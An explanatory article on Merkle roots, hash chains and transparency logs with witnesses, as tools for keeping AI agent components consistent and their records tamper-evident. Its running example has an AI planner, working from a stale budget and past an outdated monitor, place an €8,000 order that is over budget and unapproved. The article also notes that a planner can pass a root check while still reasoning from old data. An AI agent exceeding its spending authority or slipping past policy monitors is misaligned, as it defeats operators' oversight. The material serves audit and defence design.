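# Merkle roots and other state commitments for keeping AI components consistent and auditable

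## Hashes, Merkle trees and the problem of components that see different states

A state commitment is a short value, usually 32 bytes long, that a program computes from all the data a system holds at one moment. Programs that start from identical data get the same value, and any change to the data produces a different one. The value is usually the root, or topmost entry, of a Merkle tree, a structure the cryptographer Ralph Merkle developed at Stanford in the late 1970s. Bitcoin, the public logs of website certificates and several distributed databases use such trees. More recent proposals use them in AI systems where several programs read and write the same data. The programs can compare roots to check that they are working from the same data, and an auditor who kept last month's root can check whether anyone has since altered that month's records.

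### Four components and eight shared items

Take a company that lets an AI system buy its office equipment. The system has four components, a word that covers any part of an AI system that reads or writes shared state. A planner, which runs on a large language model, decides what to buy. A memory store keeps the shared records. A tool runner carries out the planner's requests, for instance by placing an order with a supplier, and a monitor checks each request against company policy before it goes out. The four share eight items:

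| No. | Item | At 09:00 | At 09:04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model version | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | Policy version | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | Remaining budget | €10,000 | €4,000 |
| 4 | Orders | none | chairs, €6,000 |
| 5 | Suppliers | three firms | three firms |
| 6 | Approvals | chairs | chairs |
| 7 | Task queue | chairs, laptops | laptops |
| 8 | Time | 09:00 | 09:04 |

Policy version 7 requires a manager's approval for any order above €5,000; the limit in version 6 was €10,000. The last row gives the time when the memory store took the snapshot. If each component entered its own clock time instead, no two copies would match.

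At 09:00 the planner reads the budget, €10,000, and starts to compare laptops. At 09:04 the tool runner orders chairs that a manager had approved, and the memory store lowers the budget to €4,000. At 09:06 the planner chooses laptops for €8,000 without rereading the budget. The monitor should stop the unapproved request, but it loaded policy version 6 last week and nobody has restarted it since, so €8,000 is still under its limit. The order goes out, €4,000 over budget and without approval, although every component followed its rules on the copy of the state it had.

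The planner's error follows from the way language-model agents work. An agent keeps a context, the text from which the model reasons, and normally only adds to it. *CoAgent* (2026), a proposal for controlling how several agents use the same resources, explains that once an agent has read a value, the value stays in its context, and the agent treats it as current in every later step, even after another program has changed the original. Fresh reads do not always help. In an example from *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (2026), a planner stores a shipping plan based on one version of a requirement. A cancellation then revises the requirement but leaves the plan unchanged. A second agent fetches the latest versions of both and still ships goods under the plan based on the old requirement.

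*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classified problems reported in these systems and put 14.7% of them under memory and state. Within that group, 36 problems concerned state inconsistency, in which updates do not reach every agent or agents use different versions of the same state. Another 42 concerned context loss, in which an agent loses information that the system had already established. These counts cover only reported problems, so they give little idea of how often agents diverge without anyone noticing.

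The other half of the problem begins a month later, when an auditor asks about the laptops. By then someone with write access to the memory store has added an approval for them and dated it 09:05. The database shows only its present contents, and the forged approval looks just like the genuine one for the chairs. The operator, who runs the system and normally holds its records, is best placed to do this. *Aquareum* (Homoliak and Szalachowski, 2020), a design for a ledger controlled by a single party, assumes that the operator may modify or remove past transactions, or keep two internally consistent copies of the ledger and show them to different clients.

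### Hashes, commitments and encodings

Sending all eight items back and forth before every action would expose the stale copies, and giving the auditor a full copy of the database every few minutes would expose the forgery. Both methods are clumsy, and the second gives the auditor data that the company may want to keep private. A hash, also called a digest, can expose both problems with a few bytes.

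Merkle's doctoral thesis, *Secrecy, Authentication, and Public Key Systems* (1979), defined a one-way hash function F by five properties. F accepts input of any size. Its output has a fixed size, which Merkle set at 100 bits for concreteness. Anyone can easily compute F(x) from x. Nobody can feasibly work back from F(x) to x. Nobody who has x can feasibly find a different input x′ with F(x′) = F(x). A common choice today is SHA-256, whose output has 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Capitalizing one letter of the input gives a very different hash. In hexadecimal, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

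State commitments also need collision resistance, which means that nobody can feasibly find any two different inputs with the same hash. The last of those five properties only protects against an outsider who starts from an existing record and looks for a substitute. The operator, who writes the records, could prepare two versions in advance, say one with the laptop approval and one without, and vary some meaningless detail in each until their hashes match. With a 100-bit hash, finding a substitute for a given record takes about 2<sup>100</sup> attempts, but finding any colliding pair takes only about 2<sup>50</sup>, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. Present hardware can manage 2<sup>50</sup> attempts. Merkle warned that a heavily used system might need longer hashes than one would expect, because if it has already accepted 2<sup>40</sup> hashes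 of 100 bits, an attacker who is content to match any one of them needs only about 2<sup>60</sup> attempts. Finding a colliding pair for SHA-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> attempts, which is far beyond any computer.

A hash becomes a commitment when its author gives it to someone else. This short published value ties the author to particular data, so the author cannot substitute other data later. Merkle's thesis gives a stock market example based on the signature scheme of Leslie Lamport and Whitfield Diffie. A client picks a secret x, computes y = F(x), and signs a paper contract with a broker under which revealing x means "sell my stock". Months later, the client reads out x over the telephone. If the client then denies giving the order, the broker shows a judge the contract and x, and the judge computes F(x) and compares it with y. In the purchasing system, the memory store could send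 the auditor a hash of the current budget at 09:04. If the company later produced a different figure, its hash would not match.

A bare hash does not keep such a figure secret, though. There are few enough plausible budgets that an auditor can hash each in turn until one matches. A designer who also wants secrecy adds random bytes to the item before hashing.

A hash function works on bytes, and one state can have many representations in bytes. JSON, a text format in which programs commonly exchange data, allows both of these for the budget at 09:04:

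```
{"currency": "EUR", "budget": 4000.00}
{"budget":4000,"currency":"EUR"}
```

Any reader would call the two lines above equal, but their hashes are unrelated. The components therefore need a canonical encoding, a rule that gives each state exactly one sequence of bytes. *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, by Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, defines such a rule for JSON. A program that follows it removes the white space between the parts, writes every number in a single form (4.50 becomes 4.5), sorts the property names, and encodes the result in UTF-8. Of the two lines above, it would produce the second. The scheme keeps lists in their original order, as it should, because a task queue with the chairs before the laptops is a different state from one with the laptops first. All components have to follow the rule exactly, since any deviation gives equal states different hashes.

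### From a single hash to a tree

The simplest state commitment is one hash over the canonical encoding of all eight items. Two components can compare it, and an auditor can keep it. But to check a single item, such as the budget, a tool runner that holds only this hash must obtain all eight items and hash them together. That is easy with eight items but burdensome with a million order records, most of which the tool runner may not be authorized to see.

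Merkle met the same difficulty while working on digital signatures. He wanted signatures that relied only on a well-tested encryption function, because he considered the public-key systems of the time too new to trust. The Lamport-Diffie scheme met this requirement. To sign one bit, the signer either reveals or withholds a secret whose hash the recipient already has. But a signer can use each set of hashes for only one message. Signing a 100-bit message took 200 hashes of 100 bits each, or 20,000 bits. For a thousand messages the recipient had to keep 2.5 megabytes per signer, and for a thousand signers 2.5 gigabytes, which Merkle wrote in 1979 "hardly seems economical".

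The signer could send each set of hashes with the message, but then an impostor could send his own set. The recipient therefore needed a way to recognise any one of a thousand genuine sets without storing them. Under Merkle's solution, which he called tree authentication, the recipient stored 100 bits per signer, the root of a tree over all the sets. He estimated that preparing a tree for a million signatures would take about an hour, at 10 microseconds per encryption. The patent, Merkle (1982), *Method of providing digital signatures*, was filed in September 1979 and granted in January 1982.

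### The tree over the eight items

Write d1 to d8 for the canonical encodings of the eight items at 09:04, and ‖ for joining two strings of bytes end to end. Laurie, Langley and Kasper (2013), in *Certificate Transparency*, the specification of the public logs of website certificates, give the formulas in the form that many systems now follow. Applied to the eight items, they are:

```
leaf:        L(i)   = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d(i))
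inner node:  N(i,j) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)
root:        R      = N(1,8)
```

N(i,j) is the node that covers items i to j. The memory store hashes each of the eight items separately to make the leaves. It then joins neighbouring leaves in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four nodes. It repeats this step to get two nodes, and once more to get the root, for a total of fifteen hashes.

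```
                        R
            /                       \
         N(1,4)                   N(5,8)
        /      \                 /      \
    N(1,2)    N(3,4)         N(5,6)    N(7,8)
    /   \     /   \          /   \     /   \
   L1   L2   L3   L4        L5   L6   L7   L8
 model policy budget orders  suppl. appr. queue time
```

R is the state root, the root over everything the system holds at that moment.

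The bytes 0x00 and 0x01 at the front keep leaves distinct from inner nodes. If the memory store left them out, N(1,2) would be the plain hash of L1 ‖ L2, which is also the leaf hash of those 64 bytes if someone presented them as an item of data. A dishonest operator could then pass off four meaningless 64-byte items as the content of R, although R came from eight real ones. With the prefixes, a leaf and an inner node never have the same hash input. Merkle had gone further in his thesis and advised a different hash function for every node, set by the user's name and the range of items that the node covers. He wanted to stop an attacker from searching for a match to many hashes at once, but the measure also separates leaves from inner nodes.

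The number of items need not be a power of two. Laurie and colleagues split a list of n items after the largest power of two below n, so seven items divide into four and three. The resulting tree is slightly lopsided, but its shape depends only on the number of items, so two components with seven items each will build trees of the same shape.

An item can itself be the root of another tree. The list of orders will grow to thousands of entries, so the memory store can build a separate tree over them and enter its root as item 4. Merkle already suggested a similar scheme, in which a clearinghouse collects the roots of all signers, builds a tree over them, and hands out a single 100-bit value that authenticates everyone's signatures. In *VCT* (2026), a system for verifiable transcripts of conversations with language models, each conversation has a root, and another tree over these roots gives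 one value for a user's whole account. When a user deletes a conversation, the system puts a special deletion root in its place, which preserves evidence of what the account held before.

### An inclusion proof for the budget

The tool runner has kept only R, 32 bytes, and wants to know the budget before it pays for anything. The memory store sends it the encoded budget d3 and three hashes: L4, N(1,2) and N(5,8). These three are the inclusion proof, the few hashes that show that one item is among those under a given root. The tool runner computes:

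```
L3     = SHA-256(0x00 ‖ d3)
N(3,4) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
N(1,4) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N(1,2) ‖ N(3,4))
R      = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N(1,4) ‖ N(5,8))
```

If the last value equals the R that the tool runner kept, €4,000 is the budget in the committed state. The tool runner has to know that the budget is item 3, because the position determines which hash goes on the left and which on the right at each step. Knowing the position also prevents the memory store from passing off another number in the state as the budget.

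Suppose the memory store sends €10,000 instead. The tool runner then computes a different L3, which changes N(3,4) and every hash above it, up to the root. To hide the change, the memory store would have to replace the three hashes it supplies with values that bring the computation back to R, which would require finding a second input that SHA-256 maps to a value already on the path. The tool runner therefore needs a reliable source for R, but it doesn't need to trust the component that supplies the proof.

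Merkle worked through the same calculation for item 5 of eight, which requires the hash of item 6, the combined hash of items 7 and 8, and the combined hash of items 1 to 4. In his first version, the sender transmitted both child hashes at every level. He then noticed that the receiver computes one hash in each pair, so the sender could transmit only the other, which halved the message.

Doubling the number of items adds one level to the tree, and so one hash to the proof. The last column of the table is for the alternative of sending a plain list of every item's hash.

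| Items | Hashes in a proof, at most | Size with SHA-256 | Size of a list of all hashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 96 bytes | 256 bytes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 320 bytes | 32 kilobytes |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 640 bytes | 32 megabytes |
| 1,000,000,000 | 30 | 960 bytes | 32 gigabytes |

In lopsided trees some items need fewer. With seven items, the last one needs two hashes and the others three.

Short proofs have prompted a return to Merkle's original subject. Signatures that can withstand quantum computers are much longer than today's, and they would lengthen the certificates that websites use to prove their names to browsers. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, builds the public logging of certificates into the certificates themselves. One optional form of certificate needs no signature, but it works only for browsers with up-to-date information.

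### Finding a difference, and keeping an order

When two components disagree, a single hash shows only that their states differ, but a tree also lets them find which item differs. For example, the monitor at 09:04 has an old policy version, and we can assume its other seven items match the memory store's. Their roots differ, so they exchange the two nodes below the root. N(5,8) is equal, which means that suppliers, approvals, task queue and time all match. N(1,4) differs, so they exchange the two nodes below it and find N(3,4) equal and N(1,2) different. A third exchange, one level further down, shows that the difference is in L2, the policy version.

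Updates also require little computation. If only the budget changes, the memory store recomputes L3, N(3,4), N(1,4) and R, and leaves the other eleven hashes as they are. With a million items, it recomputes 21 of almost two million hashes.

A hash chain is the older and simpler way of tying many items together. Each value covers the previous value and one new item:

```
c(1) = SHA-256(d(1))
c(i) = SHA-256(c(i−1) ‖ d(i))
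```

The last value in the chain depends on every item and on their order. Merkle used a chain inside his hash function. His basic building block took only 200 bits, so he fed it the first two 100-bit blocks, then the result together with the third block, and so on through the input. Extending a chain takes one hash, which suits a log of events such as "09:04 chairs ordered" and "09:06 laptops ordered". Checking an early entry takes much more work. To confirm the third of a million entries against the final value, an auditor needs c(2), the entry itself and all 999,997 entries that follow, whereas a tree would need 20 hashes. Logs that must grow steadily and also allow checks of single entries use trees with rules for growth.

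### What equal roots guarantee

If the planner and the memory store hold the same root R but different budgets, there must be a hash collision somewhere on the path from the root to the budget. Both components hashed some input to get R. If their inputs differed, those two inputs are a collision. If the inputs were the same, both components have the same value for N(1,4), and the same argument applies there and then at N(3,4). If no collision appears before the leaf, the two different budgets have the same hash, which is a collision. The argument also covers trees of different sizes, because where a leaf in one tree is in the same position as an inner node in the other, the prefixes make their inputs differ.

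If two parties hold the same root, and nobody knows a collision of the hash function, both have committed to the same bytes. Merkle gave an argument of this kind for his chained hash, said the one for the tree was similar, and added that full rigour would have to await advances in complexity theory. The step from equal roots to equal bytes is sound, but still nobody has proved that SHA-256 resists collisions. Trust in it rests on the failure of every attempt so far to find one. *Synchronic Web Digital Identity* (2025), which builds a system for sharing state out of Merkle trees, describes a one-to-one relationship between a root and the contents of its tree, given a hash function with enough collision resistance. That is a fine working rule, but it isn't literally true. There are far more possible contents than 32-byte values, so collisions must exist even though nobody knows of one.

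The reverse direction needs no such assumption. If two components follow the same rules and get different roots, their bytes differ, with certainty.

In the purchasing system, the tool runner could require every request to carry the root of the state the planner worked from. The laptop request would arrive with the 09:00 root, and the tool runner would reject it because its own root is from 09:04. This works only if the planner sends the root of the state it read. A planner that fetches the newest root just before sending, but still reasons from the €10,000 in its context, passes the check and overspends anyway. The auditor's case is simpler. An auditor who received the 09:06 root at 09:06 can recompute it from the records a month later. The approval that was added in the meantime changes L6 and therefore the root, so the two roots won't match.

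Components can have matching roots even when the committed data is false or incomplete. If the memory store had deducted €600 for the chairs instead of €6,000, all four components could agree on a root over the wrong budget. Similarly, the certificate logs of Laurie and colleagues expose wrongly issued certificates but do not prevent them. An order that no component ever wrote into item 4 also leaves no trace in the root.

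## Tamper-evident histories: from time-stamping in 1991 to public logs and their witnesses

A root that an auditor received at 09:06 commits the operator to the purchasing system's state at that time. The auditor also wants to know how the system reached that state, and whether anyone has since removed an entry from last spring. For that, the operator has to prove that each new root continues the same history as the one before. The first methods for doing this came from work on time-stamping digital documents.

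### Linked time-stamps

Anyone can set a computer's clock back, and a digital file, unlike a page in a bound notebook, may show no sign of later changes. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Haber and Stornetta proposed a service that dates the data itself, regardless of the medium that stores it. They wanted to make back-dating and forward-dating infeasible even for a user who colludes with the service.

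The client sends the service only the hash y of a document, so the contents stay private. The service returns a signed certificate with a running number, the time, the client's name, the hash and a link. The link repeats the details of the previous request and adds a hash of the previous link:

```
certificate(n) = n, time(n), client(n), y(n), L(n)
L(n)           = time(n−1), client(n−1), y(n−1), H(L(n−1))
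```

When the next request arrives, the service also tells client n who made it. Suppose a company and the service later conspire to insert an approval dated 09:05 between existing certificates for 09:04 and 09:06. The holder of the 09:06 certificate already has a signed link directly to the 09:04 request. Anyone who doubts the approval can ask that holder for the certificate, then follow the chain of clients in either direction. Forward-dating also fails, because a certificate for next month would have to contain the hash of a request that nobody has made yet.

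Haber and Stornetta acknowledged that the conspirators could still fabricate a chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check. Printing the chain's latest value in a newspaper makes this much harder, since every library that keeps the paper then holds the same value. The company Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and has published its hash in the New York Times. Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020) calls it the longest-running chain of hashes.

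### A log on a machine that an attacker may capture

An intruder who breaks into a machine may need only minutes to tidy up its log, and no newspaper comes out that often. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, considered a machine U that writes a log and only occasionally contacts a trusted machine T. A journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, followed in 1999. U and T start with a shared secret key, A(0). For each entry, U then computes three values:

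```
Y(j)   = hash(Y(j−1), encrypted entry j, type of entry j)
Z(j)   = MAC of Y(j) under the key A(j)
A(j+1) = hash("Increment Hash", A(j))
```

The first line is a hash chain. The second uses a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with the key can compute. The third replaces the key with its hash, and U then erases the old key. T, which knows A(0), can recompute every key and check the whole log. An intruder who captures U after entry 500 finds A(501) but cannot compute A(500) from it, so he cannot forge any of the first 500 entries. He can't read them either, because U derives each encryption key from the erased authentication key.

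The intruder can still delete entries. Only write-once hardware, such as a printer or a recordable disc, prevents that. Schneier and Kelsey mention that the astronomer Cliff Stoll once attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. With their scheme, T detects the deletion when U next makes contact.

No such scheme can protect what U writes after the capture, when, as Schneier and Kelsey put it, U will write "whatever the attacker wants it to write". If an intruder takes over the memory store at 09:05, the record of the chairs from 09:04 is safe, but a false approval for the laptops at 09:06 gets a valid code. They therefore let the designer choose how often U contacts T. A machine that someone might capture every minute should send its entries to T at least that often, and a machine with a fast, permanent and reliable connection doesn't need the scheme, because it can store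 its log on T directly. They also let several machines record each other's current chain values in their logs, so that an intruder who wants to rewrite one log has to deal with the copies on machines he hasn't captured.

The arrangement assumes that U starts out honest. That may not hold in the purchasing system, because the company has run the machine and held the keys from the first day, and it may want to rewrite the log.

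### The history tree

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) treats the logger, the party that keeps the log, as untrusted from the start. Clients send events to the logger, which signs and publishes a new commitment to the whole log after each one. Auditors, who need little storage of their own, demand proofs from the logger. They can ask for a membership proof, which is an inclusion proof for one event, or an incremental proof, now usually called a consistency proof, which shows that two commitments match on the events they both cover.

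With a hash chain, proving that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million took about 40 million hashes on average, or 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach cut this to about 3 kilobytes with the history tree, a Merkle tree that grows to the right. The hash of a subtree never changes once the subtree is full, so a logger can rebuild the root of any earlier version by leaving out the later events. A proof that the latest version is consistent with an earlier one takes at most two hashes per level, or 54 for 80 million events. On a single processor core, their prototype handled 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 when other hardware did the signing, and few AI agents write log entries that fast.

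Short proofs also let an auditor check only some of the events in a log. A bank's auditor and a hospital's auditor can share one logger and each check only their own client's events, as long as they occasionally exchange commitments. But the logger must have no way to tell in advance that a commitment will go unchecked. Otherwise it could tamper freely with the events that only that commitment covers. Crosby and Wallach conclude that any comparison between designs should include the work of auditing.

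They also extended the tree so that an auditor can search it. Each node carries a summary of the events below it, such as the value of the largest order, and the hash covers this summary too. An auditor who asks for all orders above €5,000 receives the branches that contain them, plus the top hash and the maximum of every branch left out. If each of those maxima is €5,000 or less, the logger has withheld no matching orders. The method relies on clients to label their events correctly when they submit them, and it covers only events that reached the log.

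### Public logs, and a proof from four entries to seven

Browsers rely on certification authorities, organizations that check who controls a website and sign a certificate confirming it. In 2011 intruders broke into one of them, the Dutch firm DigiNotar, and used its keys to issue hundreds of certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes this breach as what prompted Certificate Transparency, the system of public logs specified in 2013 as RFC 6962. An authority submits each certificate to several logs, and each log's operator returns a signed receipt as a promise to publish the certificate. Many browsers reject certificates that lack receipts from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never ordered.

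*Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, formally replaced the 2013 specification. It describes its tree as essentially the history tree, except that it handles trees that are not full differently. The replacement has had little effect on practice. Cloudflare's *Certificate Transparency for DigiCert Yeti2024 Log* lists two interfaces for the logs it monitors, the one from 2013 and a newer one based on static files.

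A log's operator regularly signs a checkpoint, which states the number of entries and the root over them. To see how two checkpoints relate, suppose the memory store keeps a log of every event in the purchasing system, in addition to the tree over the eight current items. The log has four entries at the first checkpoint and seven at the second.

```
                 R7
             /        \
        N(1,4)         N(5,7)
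        /    \         /    \
   N(1,2)  N(3,4)  N(5,6)   L7
    / \     / \     / \
   L1 L2   L3 L4   L5 L6
```

The auditor kept the first root, R4, and has just received R7. The whole consistency proof is one hash, N(5,7). Four is a power of two, so the old tree survives intact as the left half of the new one, and its root R4 is N(1,4). The auditor computes

```
SHA-256(0x01 ‖ R4 ‖ N(5,7))
```

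and compares the result with R7. If they match, the first four entries of the new log are the four that R4 covered. If the operator had altered entry 2 in the meantime, the left half of the new tree would have a different hash and the check would fail. After a successful check the auditor can throw R4 away and keep R7 for the next one.

When the old size isn't a power of two, the auditor has to rebuild both roots. From three entries to seven, the proof is L3, L4, N(1,2) and N(5,7):

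```
R3     = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N(1,2) ‖ L3)
N(3,4) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)
N(1,4) = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N(1,2) ‖ N(3,4))
R7     = SHA-256(0x01 ‖ N(1,4) ‖ N(5,7))
```

The first line must give the root the auditor already had, and the last line must give the new one. Both computations use L3, which shows that the old and new logs have the same third entry. For a log of n entries, the proof needs at most log<sub>2</sub> n hashes, rounded up, plus one. For a million entries, that is at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

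A consistency proof requires that entries stay in place forever. It works for the log because the memory store only adds to it, but it would fail for the tree of eight current items, where the new budget overwrites the old one.

### Split views and stale checkpoints

Suppose the company keeps two logs with the same first six entries. Entry 7 is a manager's approval for the laptops in the auditor's copy, but something harmless in the manager's copy, so the manager never protests. This is called equivocation, or a split view. Every consistency proof that the auditor or the manager requests will pass, because each copy is a valid log. Neither of them has any information that could reveal the other copy.

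If the auditor and the manager ever compare checkpoints, they will find two different roots for a log of seven entries, both signed by the company. Anyone can verify the signatures, so the pair is lasting evidence against the company. Even if one of them holds a checkpoint for seven entries and the other for nine, they can demand a consistency proof between the two, which the company cannot produce. The company can't repair the split later, because no future log can extend both copies, so it has to keep the auditor and the manager from ever comparing checkpoints.

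Crosby and Wallach's remedy was gossip, in which clients pass every commitment to auditors as soon as they receive it. Only one honest auditor needs to check each commitment. Certificate Transparency started without such a mechanism. Laurie and colleagues write in version 2.0 that a log operator can defeat the auditing by showing different views to different clients, and that users must therefore treat each log as a trusted third party. They place remedies outside the document's scope.

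In a rollback, the operator or someone in between serves an old checkpoint that was once valid. A design note for Sigsum, a log for signed hashes, works through such an attack (Sigsum, 2021). The attacker cannot split the log but controls every party that a certain monitor talks to. A monitor reads all new entries to look for bad ones. The attacker adds a malicious entry and keeps feeding the monitor checkpoints from before that entry. Users who hold the newer checkpoint accept the entry, while the monitor never sees it. Consistency proofs don't help, because both checkpoints belong to the same history. The monitor needs some evidence of how old its checkpoint is.

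### Witnesses

Gossip requires readers to find one another. A witness, a party outside the operator's control that stores or countersigns roots, removes that need. Haber and Stornetta proposed something similar in 1991 as an alternative to their chain. Their scheme used a document's hash to select several other clients at random, and each signed the hash together with the time, so the person requesting the time-stamp could not choose friends to sign it.

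*Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, a specification from C2SP, a project for shared cryptographic standards, sets out the modern procedure. The log's operator sends the witness a new checkpoint, the size of the last checkpoint that witness signed, and a consistency proof between the two. The witness checks the operator's signature, compares the old size with its own records, and verifies the proof. If the log hasn't grown, the two roots must be identical. The witness stores the new checkpoint and returns a timestamped cosignature only if these checks pass. It needs to keep only one checkpoint per log.

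The protocol requires the witness to compare and store checkpoints in a single step that no other request can interrupt. Without this rule, suppose the witness last signed a checkpoint for 90 entries, and requests for 100 and 120 arrive together. It might check both against 90, sign and record 120, and then overwrite that record with 100. The operator could then get a second cosignature for 120 entries, with the last twenty entries changed.

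One honest witness ensures that the log it has seen only grows. It can't rule out a split view, in which the operator keeps two conflicting copies of the log, because the operator may have shown the other copy to other witnesses. Readers protect themselves by demanding several cosignatures. If there are five witnesses and every reader insists on three cosignatures, an operator with two copies needs three for each, so at least one witness must sign both. An honest witness would refuse, but a single corrupt one could be enough for the attack. If readers insist on four, any two groups of four share at least three witnesses, so the operator would have to corrupt at least three.

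Counting cosignatures also matters when an attacker shows a monitor an old checkpoint. A witness that has signed a newer checkpoint will not sign the older one again, so a recent time on a cosignature shows that this witness had not yet signed anything newer. But if users accept three cosignatures out of five, the attacker can have three witnesses sign the newer checkpoint, withhold it from the other two, and show the monitor those two witnesses' fresh cosignatures on the old one. If all the witnesses are honest, this fools a monitor that requires only two cosignatures but not one that requires three. The protocol's developers note that monitors may need more cosignatures than users do, but the specification still lists how monitors should obtain them as undecided.

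Witnesses don't read the entries in a log. According to transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness for a firmware log cannot tell whether the firmware is legitimate. Because witnesses ignore the contents, witnessing takes few resources, and one witness can serve logs of certificates, software packages and agent actions.

Witnessing is still at an early stage. An earlier network, OmniWitness, covered logs such as Go's database of package checksums and Sigstore, a service for software signatures, but its participants struggled to keep their software and lists of logs up to date. Its successor, ArmoredWitness, uses small dedicated devices with open hardware and software. At the start of 2025, transparency.dev called it the first sustainable, operational network that could serve many kinds of log. Custodians hold fifteen devices, but Google's TrustFabric team alone operates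 the network and stakes its reputation on it. A threshold of ten out of fifteen devices therefore gives good protection against broken or stolen devices, but much less against a mistake or compromise at TrustFabric. The team acknowledges this and wants other organizations to run their own networks.

Some organizations have begun to run witnesses. IPng, an independent operator, runs a testing witness and a staging witness that has been load-tested with 50,000 logs, and it is building a production witness. Google lists development and staging witnesses and is still preparing its production one. A company could connect its agents' log to these witnesses now as a trial, but it should not yet rely on them in a legal dispute. IETF (2026), an individual draft from August, proposes a format for cases like the purchasing system, where the operator keeps the log on its own premises and sends signed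 checkpoints to outside witnesses.

### Two errors in building the tree

All of these proofs work only if each root belongs to a single list of entries. A carelessly designed tree can give two different lists the same root, even if the hash function has no weakness.

The first error is to leave out the prefixes that distinguish leaves from inner nodes. Crosby and Wallach already used such prefixes in 2009. Signing the number of entries along with the root also helps, because a tree of eight entries then cannot be presented as a list of four.

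The second error concerns levels with an odd number of nodes. Some programs fill the gap by repeating the last hash. Let a, b and c be three log entries and let c be "laptops ordered, €8,000". With H for the hash of a pair, and letters for the leaf hashes:

```
a, b, c:      H( H(a,b), H(c,c) )      the program repeats c
a, b, c, c:   H( H(a,b), H(c,c) )      the log really has c twice
```

The roots are equal, so an auditor who holds only the root cannot tell whether the company ordered the laptops once or twice. The prefixes for leaves and inner nodes do not prevent this.

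Bitcoin builds its trees this way, and in 2012 the practice was found to create a vulnerability, CVE-2012-2459. An attacker could repeat some transactions at the end of a valid block without changing its Merkle root or block hash, then send the altered block to a victim's node. The node would reject the block because of the repeated transactions and record its hash as invalid. It would then reject the genuine block too, and fall out of sync with the rest of the network. The developers kept the tree design and added a check for repeated hashes.

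Adding sequence numbers to an AI audit log does not by itself prevent this problem. The numbered lists 1a, 2b, 3c and 1a, 2b, 3c, 3c still have the same root, because the program repeats the number along with the entry. The numbers help only if they are part of the hashed bytes and every verifier checks that the entry in position 4 carries the number 4. An auditor who downloads the full list will probably notice two entries numbered 3, but a tool that only verifies inclusion proofs may not check the numbers.

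Fixed batch sizes work better. If every tree covers exactly 100 entries and the verifier enforces this, no second list can have the same root unless there is a hash collision. Without that check, two lists can still share a root. A hundred leaves give 50 nodes, then 25. Because 25 is odd, the program repeats the last node, which covers the last four entries. A list of 104 entries that ends with those four twice therefore has the same root. The last batch before a shutdown is probably the weak spot, since it often has fewer than 100 entries and the rule doesn't cover it.

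Both measures depend on a check that some verifiers may skip. The certificate logs avoid the problem through the tree's structure. With three entries, the right half of the tree is the leaf c, and with four it is the hash of a pair, so the roots differ.

### One wrong bit

A hardware error can corrupt even a correctly built tree. At 01:02 UTC on 30 June 2021, Cert Spotter, a monitor written by the software engineer Andrew Ayer, raised an alarm about Yeti 2022, a certificate log run by DigiCert. It had downloaded the first 65,569,149 entries and computed a root that differed from the one in the signed checkpoint. *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (Ayer, 2021) describes how Ayer traced the fault to entry 65,562,066, whose hash was missing from the tree. DigiCert reported that the entry had shifted by one bit before the company signed the checkpoint. Ayer then flipped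 each bit of the correct hash in turn until he found a value that was in the tree. The two hashes he posted to the mailing list differ only in their first byte, which is b7 in one and b6 in the other in hexadecimal.

DigiCert could not repair the log. Finding a certificate whose hash matched the faulty value was infeasible, and correcting the value in the tree would have required signing a second root for a tree size it had already signed. Outsiders could not have distinguished that from a split view. In *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, O'Brien (2021) announced that Chrome would retire the log from 21 July. He stressed that there was no evidence of any fault on DigiCert's part; a cosmic ray can cause such an error.

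Websites kept working because browsers required receipts from two to five logs, depending on how long a certificate was valid, and only one receipt had to come from a log that was still approved. Seven logs had already failed without affecting users. In 2022, two more Yeti logs were lost to database errors (DeBlasio, 2022, *Retiring DigiCert Yeti 2022-2/2023 Logs in Chrome*).

A company with a single audit log for its AI system has no other log to fall back on. After one flipped bit, its genuine records would fail the same check as forged ones, and the company might have to explain the failure to a court. It could reduce the risk by reading new entries back from storage and recomputing the root before signing it. In the Yeti 2022 log, the error occurred before the root was signed, so computing the root a second time from the certificates would probably have caught it. In a 2025 talk on nine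 years of running his monitor, Ayer said that an operator can recover from serving wrong entries but not from signing a wrong root.

### Twelve certificates that the owner missed

In the other well-documented failure, the logs worked as intended. Cloudflare runs a public service at the address 1.1.1.1 that translates website names into network addresses. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certification authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission. It entered all of them in public logs, where anyone could find them.

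Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, reported the certificates to a public mailing list on 3 September 2025, more than eighteen months after the first was issued. Cloudflare's timeline shows that Fina had already revoked nine, some within minutes and others after several weeks. Three were still valid on the day of Zhang's report, the oldest from May. Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and had typed in the wrong address. Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse.

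Cloudflare operates certificate logs and sells a service that warns customers about certificates like these. It said its own monitoring had failed in three ways. The monitor did not raise alerts for certificates issued to IP addresses. Its filters were too weak for the number of certificates Cloudflare legitimately orders, so staff could not keep up with manual reviews. Because the alerts were noisy, Cloudflare had not switched them on for all its domains. After outsiders noticed the certificates, Cloudflare misfiled two reports before it noticed the discussion on the mailing list.

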